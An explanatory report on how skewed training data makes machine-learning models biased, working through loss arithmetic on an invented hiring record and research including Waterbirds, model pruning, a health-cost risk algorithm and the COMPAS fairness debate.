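# How skewed training data makes AI models confidently biased without warning users

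## How a model learns an imbalance that nobody wrote as a rule

Most artificial intelligence systems in use today are machine-learning models, programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These examples, called training data, are records of the world, and the records are uneven. They contain more speech in some accents than in others, and more sentences about male carpenters than about female ones. A model trained on these records learns the unevenness, or skew, and becomes biased, meaning that its outputs shift systematically with some feature of the input. Biased outputs look like any others, so neither a hiring system's score nor a chatbot's paragraph shows that a skew helped to shape it.

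In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) trace work on the problem to a 1996 scheme by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. The scheme distinguishes bias that exists in society before anyone builds a system, bias that comes from technical design, and bias that emerges in use. Interest grew quickly after 2010, as models began to classify people as well as pictures.

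Melanie Walsh, who teaches information science at the University of Washington, examined 300 popular children's books and found that most of the common animals in them were male. A frog or a wolf was a "he" more than nine times in ten. She and her students then gave the opening of such a story to six language models, the programs behind chatbots, which work by continuing text. For example, a bear announces that it must go to the river, and the model writes what happens when it gets there. In 23,800 completions, 41% of the animals were male, 2% were female, and 57% were neutral or had no gender, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026).

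The books are a plausible source of the imbalance, and so are the people who write. When 1,300 human participants completed similar stories, they made every animal male more often than female. But the experiment does not establish the cause, because most of the models are proprietary and Walsh's team could only test them from outside. Walsh hypothesizes that the companies also steered their models towards "it" to avoid gender bias, and that the female animals disappeared as a result. The models differed a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, while Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made only 12% male and 85% neutral.

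How a skew gets from data into outputs at all is easier to see in something much smaller than a language model.

### Fitting a model to a record

A programmer could write a hiring filter by hand that accepts anyone with a relevant degree and three years of experience. If the programmer added a line that penalised every applicant from group B, anyone who read the code could find and delete it. A trained model's code has no such line. It defines a general formula with adjustable numbers, and much the same code can sort applicants or recognise birds. Training sets those numbers, which hold whatever is specific to the task.

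Training repeats one cycle. The program takes an example, such as a past applicant's file, and uses the current values of the model's adjustable numbers to compute a prediction, perhaps a probability of 0.5 that the applicant was accepted. It compares the prediction with the label, the answer attached to the example (here "accepted" or "refused"), and expresses the mismatch as a single figure, the loss. Then it calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number would have reduced the loss, moves the number a little in that direction, and goes on to the next example.

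For yes-or-no answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the model assigns probability *p* to acceptance, the loss is −ln *p* for an applicant who got in and −ln(1 − *p*) for one who did not. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. For example, a model that assigned a probability of only 0.1 to the actual outcome has a loss of 2.30.

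Now take an invented record of 1,000 past applicants. Five hundred belong to group A, and 300 of them (60%) got in. The other 500 belong to group B, and 200 of them (40%) got in. Suppose the model has nothing to go on except the group. Its average loss over the A applicants is

L(*p*) = −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*).

For group A, an even-handed prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693. A prediction of 0.6 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.673, because the slope of the loss curve, (*p* − 0.6) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), is zero only at 0.6. For group B, the same calculation gives a minimum at 0.4. Exaggerating the imbalance increases the loss, which reaches 0.984 for group A at *p* = 0.9.

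Training moves the prediction to 0.6 without anyone supplying that number. Models of this kind store a preference as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero for an even chance. In those units, the slope of the loss is *p* − 0.6, and each training step here subtracts the slope from the log-odds. If the prediction starts at 0.5, the first slope is −0.1, so the log-odds rise to 0.1 and the prediction to 0.525. The next step brings it to 0.544, and the steps shrink toward zero as the prediction approaches 0.6. The model then holds the preference as a number, about 0.41 for A and −0.41 for B.

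Using the group reduces the loss by only 0.020 per applicant, but training has no threshold below which a reduction stops counting. The formula also does not depend on why the A applicants did better. The reduction grows with the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. If the employer had accepted 90% of one group and 10% of the other, the reduction would have been 0.368.

Real files contain more than an applicant's group. Suppose one applicant from each group has the same reference letter, which multiplies anyone's odds of acceptance by 1.2. The A applicant's odds rise from 60 to 40, or 1.5, to 1.8, a probability of 64%. The B applicant's odds rise from 0.67 to 0.8, a probability of 44%. An employer who accepts everyone above 50% would accept the A applicant and reject the B applicant, despite their identical letters.

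The outcome depends on the applicant's group for any file that multiplies the odds of acceptance by between 0.67 and 1.5, not just by 1.2. A B applicant needs a file that multiplies the odds by more than 1.5 to clear the cut. An A applicant needs only more than 0.67, so even a file that counts mildly against acceptance can be enough. The cut also turns a 20-point difference in probability into a yes for one applicant and a no for the other, so the decisions can be more uneven than the record behind them. Yet the probabilities themselves fit that record well, and someone who checked them against past outcomes would find nothing wrong.

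### Why deleting the group column is not enough

The natural repair is to delete the column that holds the group. It works if nothing else in the file carries the same information.

Suppose the file also names a college. Nine in ten A applicants went to North College, nine in ten B applicants went to South College, and past acceptances depended only on the group. North's 500 graduates are then 450 As and 50 Bs, of whom 270 and 20 got in, for an acceptance rate of 58%. South's rate is 42%. A model trained on the college instead of the group learns to predict these two rates. Its loss is 0.680, which is about two thirds of the reduction in loss that the group column gave. For applicants with the reference letter, the predictions become 62% for North and 46% for South, so the 50% cutoff again accepts one and rejects the other. As a result, 90% of the As with that letter get in, compared with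 10% of the Bs.

The college is a proxy, a feature that stands in for another. A model can combine proxies to infer an applicant's group more accurately. If a postcode separates the groups as sharply as the college does, and independently of it, then an applicant with both features typical of A has an almost 99% probability of belonging to A, and the prediction returns to 0.598. The employer could also delete the college and the postcode, but would then lose any real information the college carries about what an applicant knows.

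Text, images and sound have no column to delete. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine language models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, and recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the moment of answering. She then fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the applicant model above but with more inputs, to tell from those numbers which dialect the problem was written in. It was right at least 99% of the time for all nine models. Nobody had told the language models that dialects exist as a category. The information came from the spelling and grammar, and was still present in the internal state when the models answered. This shows that a model could base its answers on dialect, and Yang has other evidence on whether it does.

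### The next word as the label

A language model needs no committee to supply labels. The first and largest stage of its training, pre-training, runs on ordinary text, and the label at each point is whatever comes next. Yang writes the loss on a text *x* as

ℓ(*x*; θ) = (1/|*x*|) Σ CE(*f*θ(*x*)ᵤ, *x*ᵤ₊₁).

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *f*θ(*x*)ᵤ for the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at position *u*. The token that actually follows is *x*ᵤ₊₁, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The sum and division average the cross-entropy over the text.

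A language model has tens of thousands of possible answers where the hiring model had two, but its loss is still lowest when each answer's predicted probability equals its share in the data. If "he" follows "the carpenter said that" nine times in ten, and nothing else in the context helps, the loss is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9.

Trained models mostly behave as this arithmetic would suggest. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for a range of occupations in ten open models. For carpenters, nine models rank "he" first and one ranks "they" first. For cashiers, five rank "he" first, four "she" and one "they". One mid-sized Olmo model ranks "she" first for accountants, bakers and brokers, unlike nearly all the others, so the rankings don't simply reflect a stereotype that every model shares. The list also doesn't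 show how strong each preference is, since "he" ranks first whether its probability is 51% or 99%.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines texts in which the prompt left the person's gender open, and finds that occupation had the largest effect on the gender the model chose. The odds that the person was a woman were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist, and 8.21 times as high for a secretary. If half the artists were women, 0.6% of the carpenters and 89% of the secretaries would be women. Occupation had the same kind of effect here as group had for the job applicants, but a far stronger one.

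Tracing such outputs to the training data requires access to that data, which most companies keep private. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied an exception, the first OLMo 7B model, which was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from a public collection called Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. Then they had the model continue neutral, flattering and unflattering openings about the same occupations, and counted again. In the data, only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female, with homemakers leaning the most at 84.8%. The proportions in the model's own texts closely followed those in the data. The loss function gives reason to expect this correlation, but nobody retrained the model on an altered collection to see whether the proportions would change.

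### Three ways for data to be skewed

The problem in the applicant record was the labels. Training data can also contain too few examples of some group, or pair two features so often that one predicts the other. Distinguishing these problems matters because a fix for one may not help with another.

The simplest cause of a learned imbalance is scarcity. When a group has few examples, the model has little to learn from, and errors on that group barely raise the average loss that training tries to reduce. In *AfriVox*, Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026) tested speech models on African languages and accents and found wide differences in quality, even among languages that the models officially support. They then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, further on three Nigerian languages, which cut its rate of wrongly transcribed words by as much as 54%. Such a large improvement from extra examples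 is good evidence that the lack of them had caused much of the problem.

In language, at least, a huge quantity of common examples only partly makes up for a shortage of rare ones. Yang compared the adjustments that a training step would make for the same problem written in two dialects, and found that they differed more than the adjustments for two unrelated documents in standard English. Some of the difference between dialects begins with the way a model cuts text into tokens. For example, "building" may be one token and "buildin'" three. But tokenization can't be the only cause, because the gap in accuracy between the dialects remained when Yang fed in all the text letter by letter. The gap appeared in every family of models she tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

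The standard example of a lopsided pairing is a set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and called the result Waterbirds. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The 4,795 training images divide like this:

| | Land background | Water background |
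|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that ignored the bird and looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images. The background is a spurious correlation, which helps on the training data but fails when a duck is in a field. The model never receives "land" or "water" as a separate input, but it can pick up the background from the pixels.

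After standard training, the model that Sagawa and colleagues tested classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but had learned little from those rare pictures that carried over to new ones. When the researchers added a strong penalty that kept the model from fitting every training image, the gap between groups appeared in training too. Accuracy on new images still averaged 95.7%, but in the worst group it was 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones. Training reduces the average error across all the training images, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of them.

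The effect was still easy to reproduce seven years later. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) measured 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% in the worst group. (The overall figures in the two papers are not quite comparable, because the earlier paper weights each group by its share of the training data.) When they removed the 240 training images that break the pairing, accuracy dropped to 68.4% overall and 33.4% in the worst group, which is worse than random guessing. So a few exceptions in the training data reduce the problem, even when there are too few to eliminate it.

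They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general model for images and text, without training it on the birds. They told it to ignore the background, and it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst group. Some of its mistakes may be due to birds that are hard to identify, but the gap between groups suggests that the instruction did not fully work.

The same mechanism affects models trained on pictures of people as well as birds. In a collection of 162,770 celebrity portraits, only 1,387 show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on these portraits to recognise hair colour, and it was right 94.8% of the time on average but 41.1% of the time in its worst group.

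Biased labels are harder to detect than scarce data or a lopsided pairing. The label "accepted" records what a committee decided, which may not be what the applicant deserved, and the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from that label. A model that exactly reproduces an unfair committee's decisions therefore gets the best possible score. More data from the same committee only makes the model's estimates of the 60 and the 40 more precise, and a test that uses the committee's decisions as the correct answers won't reveal the bias. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) identifies another source of bias in the annotators whom companies hire to label data, who bring their own cultural perspectives and selective attention to the job.

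Running text can be skewed in the same way, depending on who wrote it. Carolin Holtermann of the University of Hamburg, who co-led a study of language models and German dialects, told the broadcaster DW that a model may pick up what other people write about dialect speakers. The training data can therefore be skewed in two ways at once, with too little text by dialect speakers and a lot of unkind text about them. Collecting more dialect writing would help with the shortage, but the unkind text might remain in the data.

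### What the word "bias" commits one to

So far, this report has used "bias" to mean a measurable shift, but many people hear an accusation in the word. Researchers also disagree about what it means. Jarrahi and colleagues ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on the abstracts of 6,520 articles on bias in AI. They found two broad conceptions. In the technical one, bias concerns how well an algorithm performs, and some authors treat it as a setting to tune. In the sociotechnical one, bias concerns what a system does to people.

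In one sense, every model needs bias. Jarrahi and colleagues quote a 1995 argument by Thomas Dietterich and Eun Bae Kong that any set of examples fits endlessly many rules, which predict different outcomes for the next case. Without some preference among those rules, every outcome stays equally likely and the model learns nothing from the examples. A preference for simple rules is a bias in this sense, and it lets a model recognise a bird it has never seen. It may also lead the model to rely on the background, if water is simpler to pick out than a beak.

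In its narrower, descriptive sense, bias is a systematic shift in outputs linked to a feature of the input, and it is morally neutral. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias can only be defined relative to a reference, such as the distribution in the data or a norm that people have chosen. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would suggest. A different reference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in a trade and make up 35% of the people in a model's texts about it. The texts lean female compared with the workforce, but male compared with an even split.

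Whether a shift is unfair depends on facts outside the training data. Calling a duck a landbird is a mistake, but it wrongs no one. The gap between the two applicants with the same letter, at 64% and 44%, may be unfair. If group A holds a licence that the job requires and group B does not, the gap looks reasonable and perhaps too small. If A and B are ethnic groups and the old committee held one of them to a higher standard, the model has learned to discriminate. The training data, the loss and the predictions would be the same in both cases.

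## Four views of where the fault lies

Researchers disagree about what to blame when a model's outputs lean towards one group. Some blame the training data, some the way the model learns from it, and others the people who chose what the model should predict. Still others think nothing went wrong, because the groups really do differ and the model has predicted the difference correctly. The disagreement matters in practice, because an employer who collects more applicant files gains little if the problem is what the word "accepted" records. Few researchers think only one of these can ever be at fault, but they differ a good deal on which explains most of the problem.

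### A model reflects what it is fed

The best-known argument for blaming the data came in June 2020, in a dispute over a program called PULSE. Researchers at Duke University had built PULSE to turn a pixelated picture of a face into a sharp portrait that, when shrunk, would match the pixelated one. When someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a portrait of a white man. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), he traced the white faces to the training photographs, which mainly showed white people. If the same system had learned from photographs taken in Senegal, he wrote, everyone would look African.

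LeCun gave his reasons in later tweets, which the online magazine The Gradient collected. Seven years earlier, most systems had relied on features that programmers designed by hand, and their choice of features could favour some people over others. Deep learning has largely replaced that step with generic networks that learn their own features from raw pixels, so bias now enters mainly through the data. He argued that choosing one standard kind of network over another does not favour people of a certain type, and that the efficient fix is to show the network each category of example equally often during training.

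A note added to the PULSE paper also points to an imbalance. The program drew its faces from an existing generator, StyleGAN, which the note says produces white faces much more often than faces of people of colour. The paper cites a study by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of generated portraits showed white people and 10.1% showed Black people. The 72.6% figure fits LeCun's explanation, but confirming it would also require knowing the share of white people in the training photographs. If that share were 60%, the generator would be exaggerating the imbalance in its data.

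The standard example in employment is a hiring tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 and later abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral towards that word but could not rule out that it would find substitutes. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated hiring advice, notes that such tools can learn a bias against women from past hiring decisions.

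A shortage of women's résumés alone would not produce such a penalty, though. If an employer had accepted the few women in its record as often as the men, a model would minimize its loss by giving both the same prediction. The penalty on the word therefore suggests that the labels were biased too, so people who blame the labels can also cite the Amazon case.

Many people who build software share LeCun's emphasis on data. De Souza Santos, de Lima and Magalhães (2023), in *The Perspective of Software Professionals on Algorithmic Racism*, asked 73 professionals to pick the primary way to avoid racism in algorithms. Of these, 44% chose more diverse data sets, a little over 20% chose more diverse teams, and about 9% chose more diverse models and techniques. The respondents came from the researchers' own contacts and one large South American company, and only three were data scientists, so the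 survey is better evidence of what is widely believed than of which methods work.

Other researchers quickly replied to LeCun. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, told him that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to dataset bias. In a talk that year, she had complained that people understood the need to diversify the data but overlooked social and structural problems. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, agreed that biased data produce biased systems, but added that some systems are biased whatever the data, that nobody can build a perfectly unbiased dataset, and that models often amplify small skews in the data. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that showing a model each category equally often is itself a choice about the algorithm.

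El Mahdi El Mhamdi objected that the choice of loss matters. He wrote that if a system learned from the whole American population, squared error, a common loss, would make almost everyone look white, while absolute error might make more people look Black. A one-pixel example can test this. Suppose the pixel is light (1) in 70% of the training faces and dark (0) in the other 30%, and nothing else helps to predict it. Squared error is lowest at 0.7, a lightish grey. Absolute error is lowest at 1, so a model trained on it always predicts a light pixel. The direction in this example is the opposite of the one El Mhamdi gave, but his main point holds, because the two losses give different results from the same faces, and with absolute error the minority's dark pixels have no effect on the prediction.

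LeCun answered that he had never said data were the only cause. He listed five sources of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and the way people deploy it. He maintained that the data matter most in current systems and were clearly to blame in the case of PULSE.

Charles Isbell, another computer scientist in the exchange, worried that blaming the data gives the designer of an algorithm less reason to examine the assumptions built into it. Interviews with experts on AI in healthcare suggest that the worry is realistic. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* quotes one developer who said the team was "definitely using biased data sets" because those were the data they could get.

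If the data are the main cause, a model's skew should be about as large as the skew in its training data. The model's skew should also mostly disappear when developers train the same network in the same way on balanced examples.

### The learning method adds to the fault

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made the general case against this position in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021). She calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. She argues that some model designs do more harm than others when trained on the same data, and that developers who know this can use remedies that cost less than collecting data.

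Hooker also argues that rebalancing a dataset is demanding, because one must know in advance which sensitive features cause the trouble and have complete labels for those features and all their proxies. The invented applicant record met both conditions because it had a column for the group and only two proxies, but a collection of a billion web pages meets neither. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues, who work on medical images, agree with her in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021). They add that balanced data often can't be had, because the records come from an unequal society.

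Errors on a rare group barely raise the average loss, so anything that limits how much a model can learn will tend to reduce its accuracy most on that group. Developers routinely limit their models, usually for good reasons unrelated to any group.

One such limit is the length of training, which Hooker counts among the choices that affect underrepresented groups. Suppose an employer accepted 90% of applicants from each of two groups, but one group made up 95% of the applicants and the other 5%. The model stores one number for each group and starts both predictions at 50%. Each training step follows the slope of the average loss over all applicants, so it moves each group's number in proportion to the group's share. After 20 steps, the model gives the large group an 88% chance of acceptance and the small group 59%. The small group needs about 400 steps to reach 88%. The employer treated both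 groups the same, but a developer who stopped after 20 steps because the average loss had nearly levelled off would have created a gap of 29 points.

Compression is another. A phone can't run a very large network, so developers often prune it, which means deleting most of its adjustable numbers, typically those closest to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in the same celebrity portraits that Sagawa and colleagues used. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to reduce the effect of chance differences between runs. Pruning 95% of the numbers lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly called someone blond rose by 49.5% for men and by 6.3% for everyone else. Blond men are again the rare group, at 0.85% of the training set, compared with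 14% for other blond people.

These are relative increases from different starting points, and the full results are more mixed. The men's rate went from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the rate for everyone else was already 4.1%. The opposite mistake, missing someone who is blond, had a relative increase of 8.4% for men and 40.3% for everyone else. Total errors grew by almost exactly a quarter in both groups. The result for age was clearer, with total errors rising by 49% for older men and 8% for young men.

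Other tests of pruning support the idea, with some limits. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found that pruned models lose the most accuracy on rare or complex classes, after controlling for network type, dataset and pruning technique. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found a notable increase in bias between groups when 95% to 99.5% of the model's weights were removed, and only for some protected attributes.

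Hooker's most uncomfortable example is perhaps privacy protection, because it is meant to protect the people in the data. Under differential privacy, a developer limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one training example. The usual method caps how much a single example can adjust the model, then adds random noise. The cap most affects rare examples that the model still gets wrong, since these would normally cause large adjustments. A small group also has few examples to outweigh the noise. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained models to classify the gender of faces with and without this protection. The private model was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in the ordinary model.

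LeCun's defenders can fairly answer much of this by saying that neither pruning nor noise singles out any group. Both hurt whichever group is rare in the data. On this view, who is harmed depends on the data, and how badly depends on the design. The argument is less convincing for complex groups, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov and *Prune Responsibly* both found to suffer as well. A group that is harder to learn won't get equal accuracy from equal numbers of examples.

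If Hooker is right, the gap between groups will change when developers alter the design but not the data, and some of the gap will remain even when the groups are the same size.

### The task and its labels are at fault

A model can have plenty of data on every group and an excellent training method, and still be trained to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest demonstration. It examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this kind score about 200 million people a year in the United States. The researchers had the program's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later medical records, which is unusual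 access for outsiders studying a commercial system.

Their main sample, from a large academic hospital, covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The program gave each patient a risk score. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctor, who decided whether the extra care would help. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but the developers had left race out.

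If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

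The disparity came from the label the program was trained to predict, which was a patient's cost in the following year. It predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients were insured, so lack of insurance can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several others, including transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. They mention a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care. Whatever the causes, Black patients got lower scores than equally ill white patients because less money was spent on their care, and the researchers concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means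 being racially biased on health".

To estimate the effect on enrolment, they simulated a fairer selection. They compared the white patients just above the cutoff with the Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the two were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation uses the patients' actual illnesses, which a program would have to predict, so it is a better measure of the disparity than of what a repair could achieve.

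A further experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, again without race, and changed only the label. The models predicted total cost, avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% Black under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at predicting cost. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those the total-cost model ranked highest.

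Doctors did not make up the difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

More records of the same kind would not have helped, as with the hiring committee's decisions. There were also reasons to choose cost. Insurers record it completely, the care program aimed partly to save money, and an evaluation of the ten most widely used programs of this type judged them on how well they predicted it.

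Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* that talk of bias hides who decides what counts as a good label. They begin with Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. In 2015 the company's algorithm failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans, and the company cancelled their accounts. An engineer would conclude that the training data had too few Indigenous names and add more. Miceli and her colleagues don't dispute that diagnosis, but they think it leaves out the more important questions of what a real name is, who gets to decide, and whether Facebook needs the rule at all.

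Miceli and colleagues argue that data never represent an absolute truth, because people with particular interests always decide what to record and how to sort it. They therefore object to the usual definition of bias in data as a distortion, which assumes an undistorted truth to compare the data with. They apply this to annotation, arguing that the client who wrote the instructions makes a more important judgement than the workers who label the data. These workers are often poorly paid and follow categories that managers and clients have set, yet much research tries to find and correct their personal prejudices.

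They also doubt that a more accurate system is always a better one. Commercial programs for classifying gender made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and training on more varied photographs can reduce such errors. But police have long watched Black people more closely than others, and a face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone might make that surveillance easier. In *Five views on the foundations of data science* (Kristal, McCradden and colleagues, 2026), Melissa McCradden similarly rejects the idea that one choice is neutral and the rest are biased. She argues that modelling whatever pattern the data contain is also a choice about values, and so is deciding not to look for bias.

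This critique and the health study both put the fault in the label, but they are in tension. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a bad label because they had a better measure of illness. If every record only reflects someone's worldview, it is harder to explain why a count of chronic conditions should take precedence over cost. Miceli and colleagues could answer that the count is better for patients and cost is better for the insurer, and that they want people to discuss whom a label serves.

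People who blame the task predict that changing the label can change who benefits, even if the data about each person and the training method stay the same. They also predict that no amount of balancing the data will fix a model trained to predict the wrong label.

### A skewed output can be a correct prediction

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that if the label is good and the groups still differ, a model should be allowed to show the difference. Their paper *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) grew out of the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica had studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high risk. Many readers took this as proof of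 bias.

Corbett-Davies and Goel start from a judge's decision whether to detain a defendant. Let *r* be the probability that the defendant will commit a violent crime if released, *b* the benefit of preventing the crime, and *c* the cost of detention. The expected benefit of detention is *rb*, so detention is worthwhile when *rb* ≥ *c*, or *r* ≥ *c*/*b*. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. They argue that the fair policy is to estimate *r* as accurately as possible and hold everyone to the same threshold. Any other rule detains more people for the same level of public safety.

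That policy will usually produce different error rates for different groups, even with perfect estimates. In an invented example with two groups of 100 defendants, everyone's true risk is either 10% or 30%, and the judge detains those above 25%.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% risk (released) | 80 | 40 |
| Defendants with a 30% risk (detained) | 20 | 60 |
| Would not reoffend | 86 | 78 |
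| Would not reoffend, but detained | 14 | 42 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 54% |

The false positive rate, the share of harmless defendants whom the judge detains, is more than three times as high in group D. The judge treats any two people with the same risk alike, but the rate is higher because more of group D is above the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. How a rule treats people at the threshold shows whether it is fair, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold.

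Corbett-Davies and Goel think this is much of what happened in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They fitted their own risk model to the county's data and worked out how to equalise the two groups' false positive rates. If the detention threshold starts at 25% for everyone, the least harmful way is to lower it to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper gives these two figures the other way round, but its argument works only in this order.) Courts would then detain some white defendants who pose little risk and release some Black defendants who pose a considerable risk. Since most violence happens between people who know each other, much of the harm from those releases would fall on Black neighbourhoods.

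One could also equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this by averaging high and low risks together for Black defendants, but the rates became equal only when the scores were barely better than chance. They described the Black defendants detained at that point as "simply unlucky".

They make a similar argument about deleting the column that records group membership. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, because the score ignored sex. A judge who relied on it would detain women who posed less risk than some of the men he released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate assessments for women.

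Corbett-Davies and Goel say that past discrimination helped produce the existing differences, and that governments may want to reduce them. They do not claim that the differences are just, but they argue that a model whose predictions accurately reflect a real difference is not what needs fixing.

The reply to this argument is that a model can accurately predict a tainted record and still be wrong about the world. Courts observe only arrests and convictions, not the crimes themselves. Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods break the law, and that police catch 60% of the offenders in the one they patrol heavily and 30% in the other. The arrest rates are then 12% and 6%. A model that knows the neighbourhood will predict both rates correctly, but it will rate people in the first as twice as dangerous as people in the second, though both groups offend at the same rate. A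 model without that information would give everyone 9%, which would predict arrests less well but rank offenders better. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Julian Nyarko and two colleagues at Harvard warn that giving risk models every available piece of data can make them worse, because the models usually do not measure the thing they aim to predict.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the point in principle and call it label bias. They note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, especially drug use, and they see no easy solution. They advise predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe to be less affected. They also warn that a score can match outcomes equally well in every group and still discriminate. For example, a bank that judged applicants only by postcode and ignored their income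 could refuse loans to creditworthy Black applicants in poor areas. The two sides therefore agree more in theory than on particular cases, where they dispute how much of a recorded difference, such as the 21% and the 12%, comes from what people did and how much from how closely they were watched.

If the difference is real, it should remain when someone measures the outcome more reliably, and removing it from the predictions should make them less accurate. Better measurement should shrink a difference that comes from the record, along with the apparent loss of accuracy from removing it.

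### The facts that would settle it

Some of the dispute is about values, such as whether Facebook should ask for real names, and no experiment will settle that. Much of the rest can be tested. Researchers can compare the skew in a model's outputs with the skew in its training data to see whether the model copied the imbalance or enlarged it. They can test the effect of the network, the length of training or the degree of compression by varying each while keeping the data fixed. They can also balance the data, retrain the model, and check how much of the gap remains and whether it comes from groups that are harder to learn or from labels that were wrong from the start.

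The hardest question is how far the labels differ from what they are supposed to record, because answering it requires a second measurement that most developers do not have. Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records to compare with the bills.

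## Does a model copy an imbalance or enlarge it?

The invented hiring model copied the old committee's acceptance rates exactly, giving applicants from group A a 60% chance of acceptance and applicants from group B a 40% chance. But an employer has to turn each probability into a yes or a no, and that step can enlarge a gap even when the model's probabilities are accurate.

### From a probability to an answer

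Suppose the model knows only each applicant's group. An employer who accepts everyone scored above 50% then accepts all of group A and none of group B, so a 20-percentage-point gap in the record becomes a 100-point gap in the decisions. If the employer instead accepted applicants at random, with a probability of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, the gap would stay at 20 points.

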